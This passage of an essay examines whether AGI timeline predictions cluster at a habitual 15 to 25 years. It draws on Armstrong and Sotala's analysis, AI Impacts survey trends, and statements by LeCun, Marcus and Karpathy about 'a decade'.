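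Armstrong and Sotala's paper is disputed because its comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts noticed that Brooks, Kurzweil and three other people appeared in both groups, and Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

The clustering doesn't depend on that column. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by profession, 54% of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", and 27% in a 15-year window is not a strong pattern. AI Impacts found better evidence of a habit: predictions made before and after 2000 had similar distributions of years remaining. If people had been estimating a date, the time remaining should have shrunk as the date approached.

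The AI Impacts surveys since 2016 don't fit the habit of always placing AGI the same number of years away, because the time remaining fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. But 18 years is within Armstrong and Sotala's range, as are the 24 and 21 years implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's dates of 2050 and 2047. If a 2026 survey again put HLMI 18 years away, in 2044, that would be a reason to suspect that researchers have settled on a number of years they find comfortable.

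#### What it means to say "a decade"

Someone who repeats "a decade" or "twenty years" every year pushes the implied date back by a year each time. This can be reasonable if a researcher learns each year that the remaining problems are about a year harder than they looked. But that is unlikely to happen every year, so a horizon that never changes is more likely to be a figure of speech.

Armstrong and Sotala give another reason for caution. They distinguish progress by grind, which takes lots of work and money, from progress by insight, which takes a new idea. Their example of an insight is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but not when an insight will come. Marcus, LeCun and Karpathy all say AGI needs something beyond bigger LLMs, so when they name a decade they are partly predicting when insights will come. Their ranges ought to extend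 further in both directions than "ten years" suggests.

A decade is also short enough for people to check, unlike 16 to 25 years. LeCun said "at least a decade" in March 2024, but in April 2026 he ruled out only the next five years, so he hasn't been repeating the phrase. According to the Antithesis summary, Marcus said at least a decade in 2026, but his earlier bounds were fixed years, which don't move later as time passes.

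Karpathy is the hardest to judge. He got his estimate of a decade by averaging his intuitions, without modeling the remaining steps, which is how Armstrong and Sotala would expect someone to arrive at a habitual figure. But he has given it only once in a dated statement that implies a year, which isn't enough to show a habit. If he says "a decade" again in 2027, the interviewer should ask whether he means 2035 or 2037.
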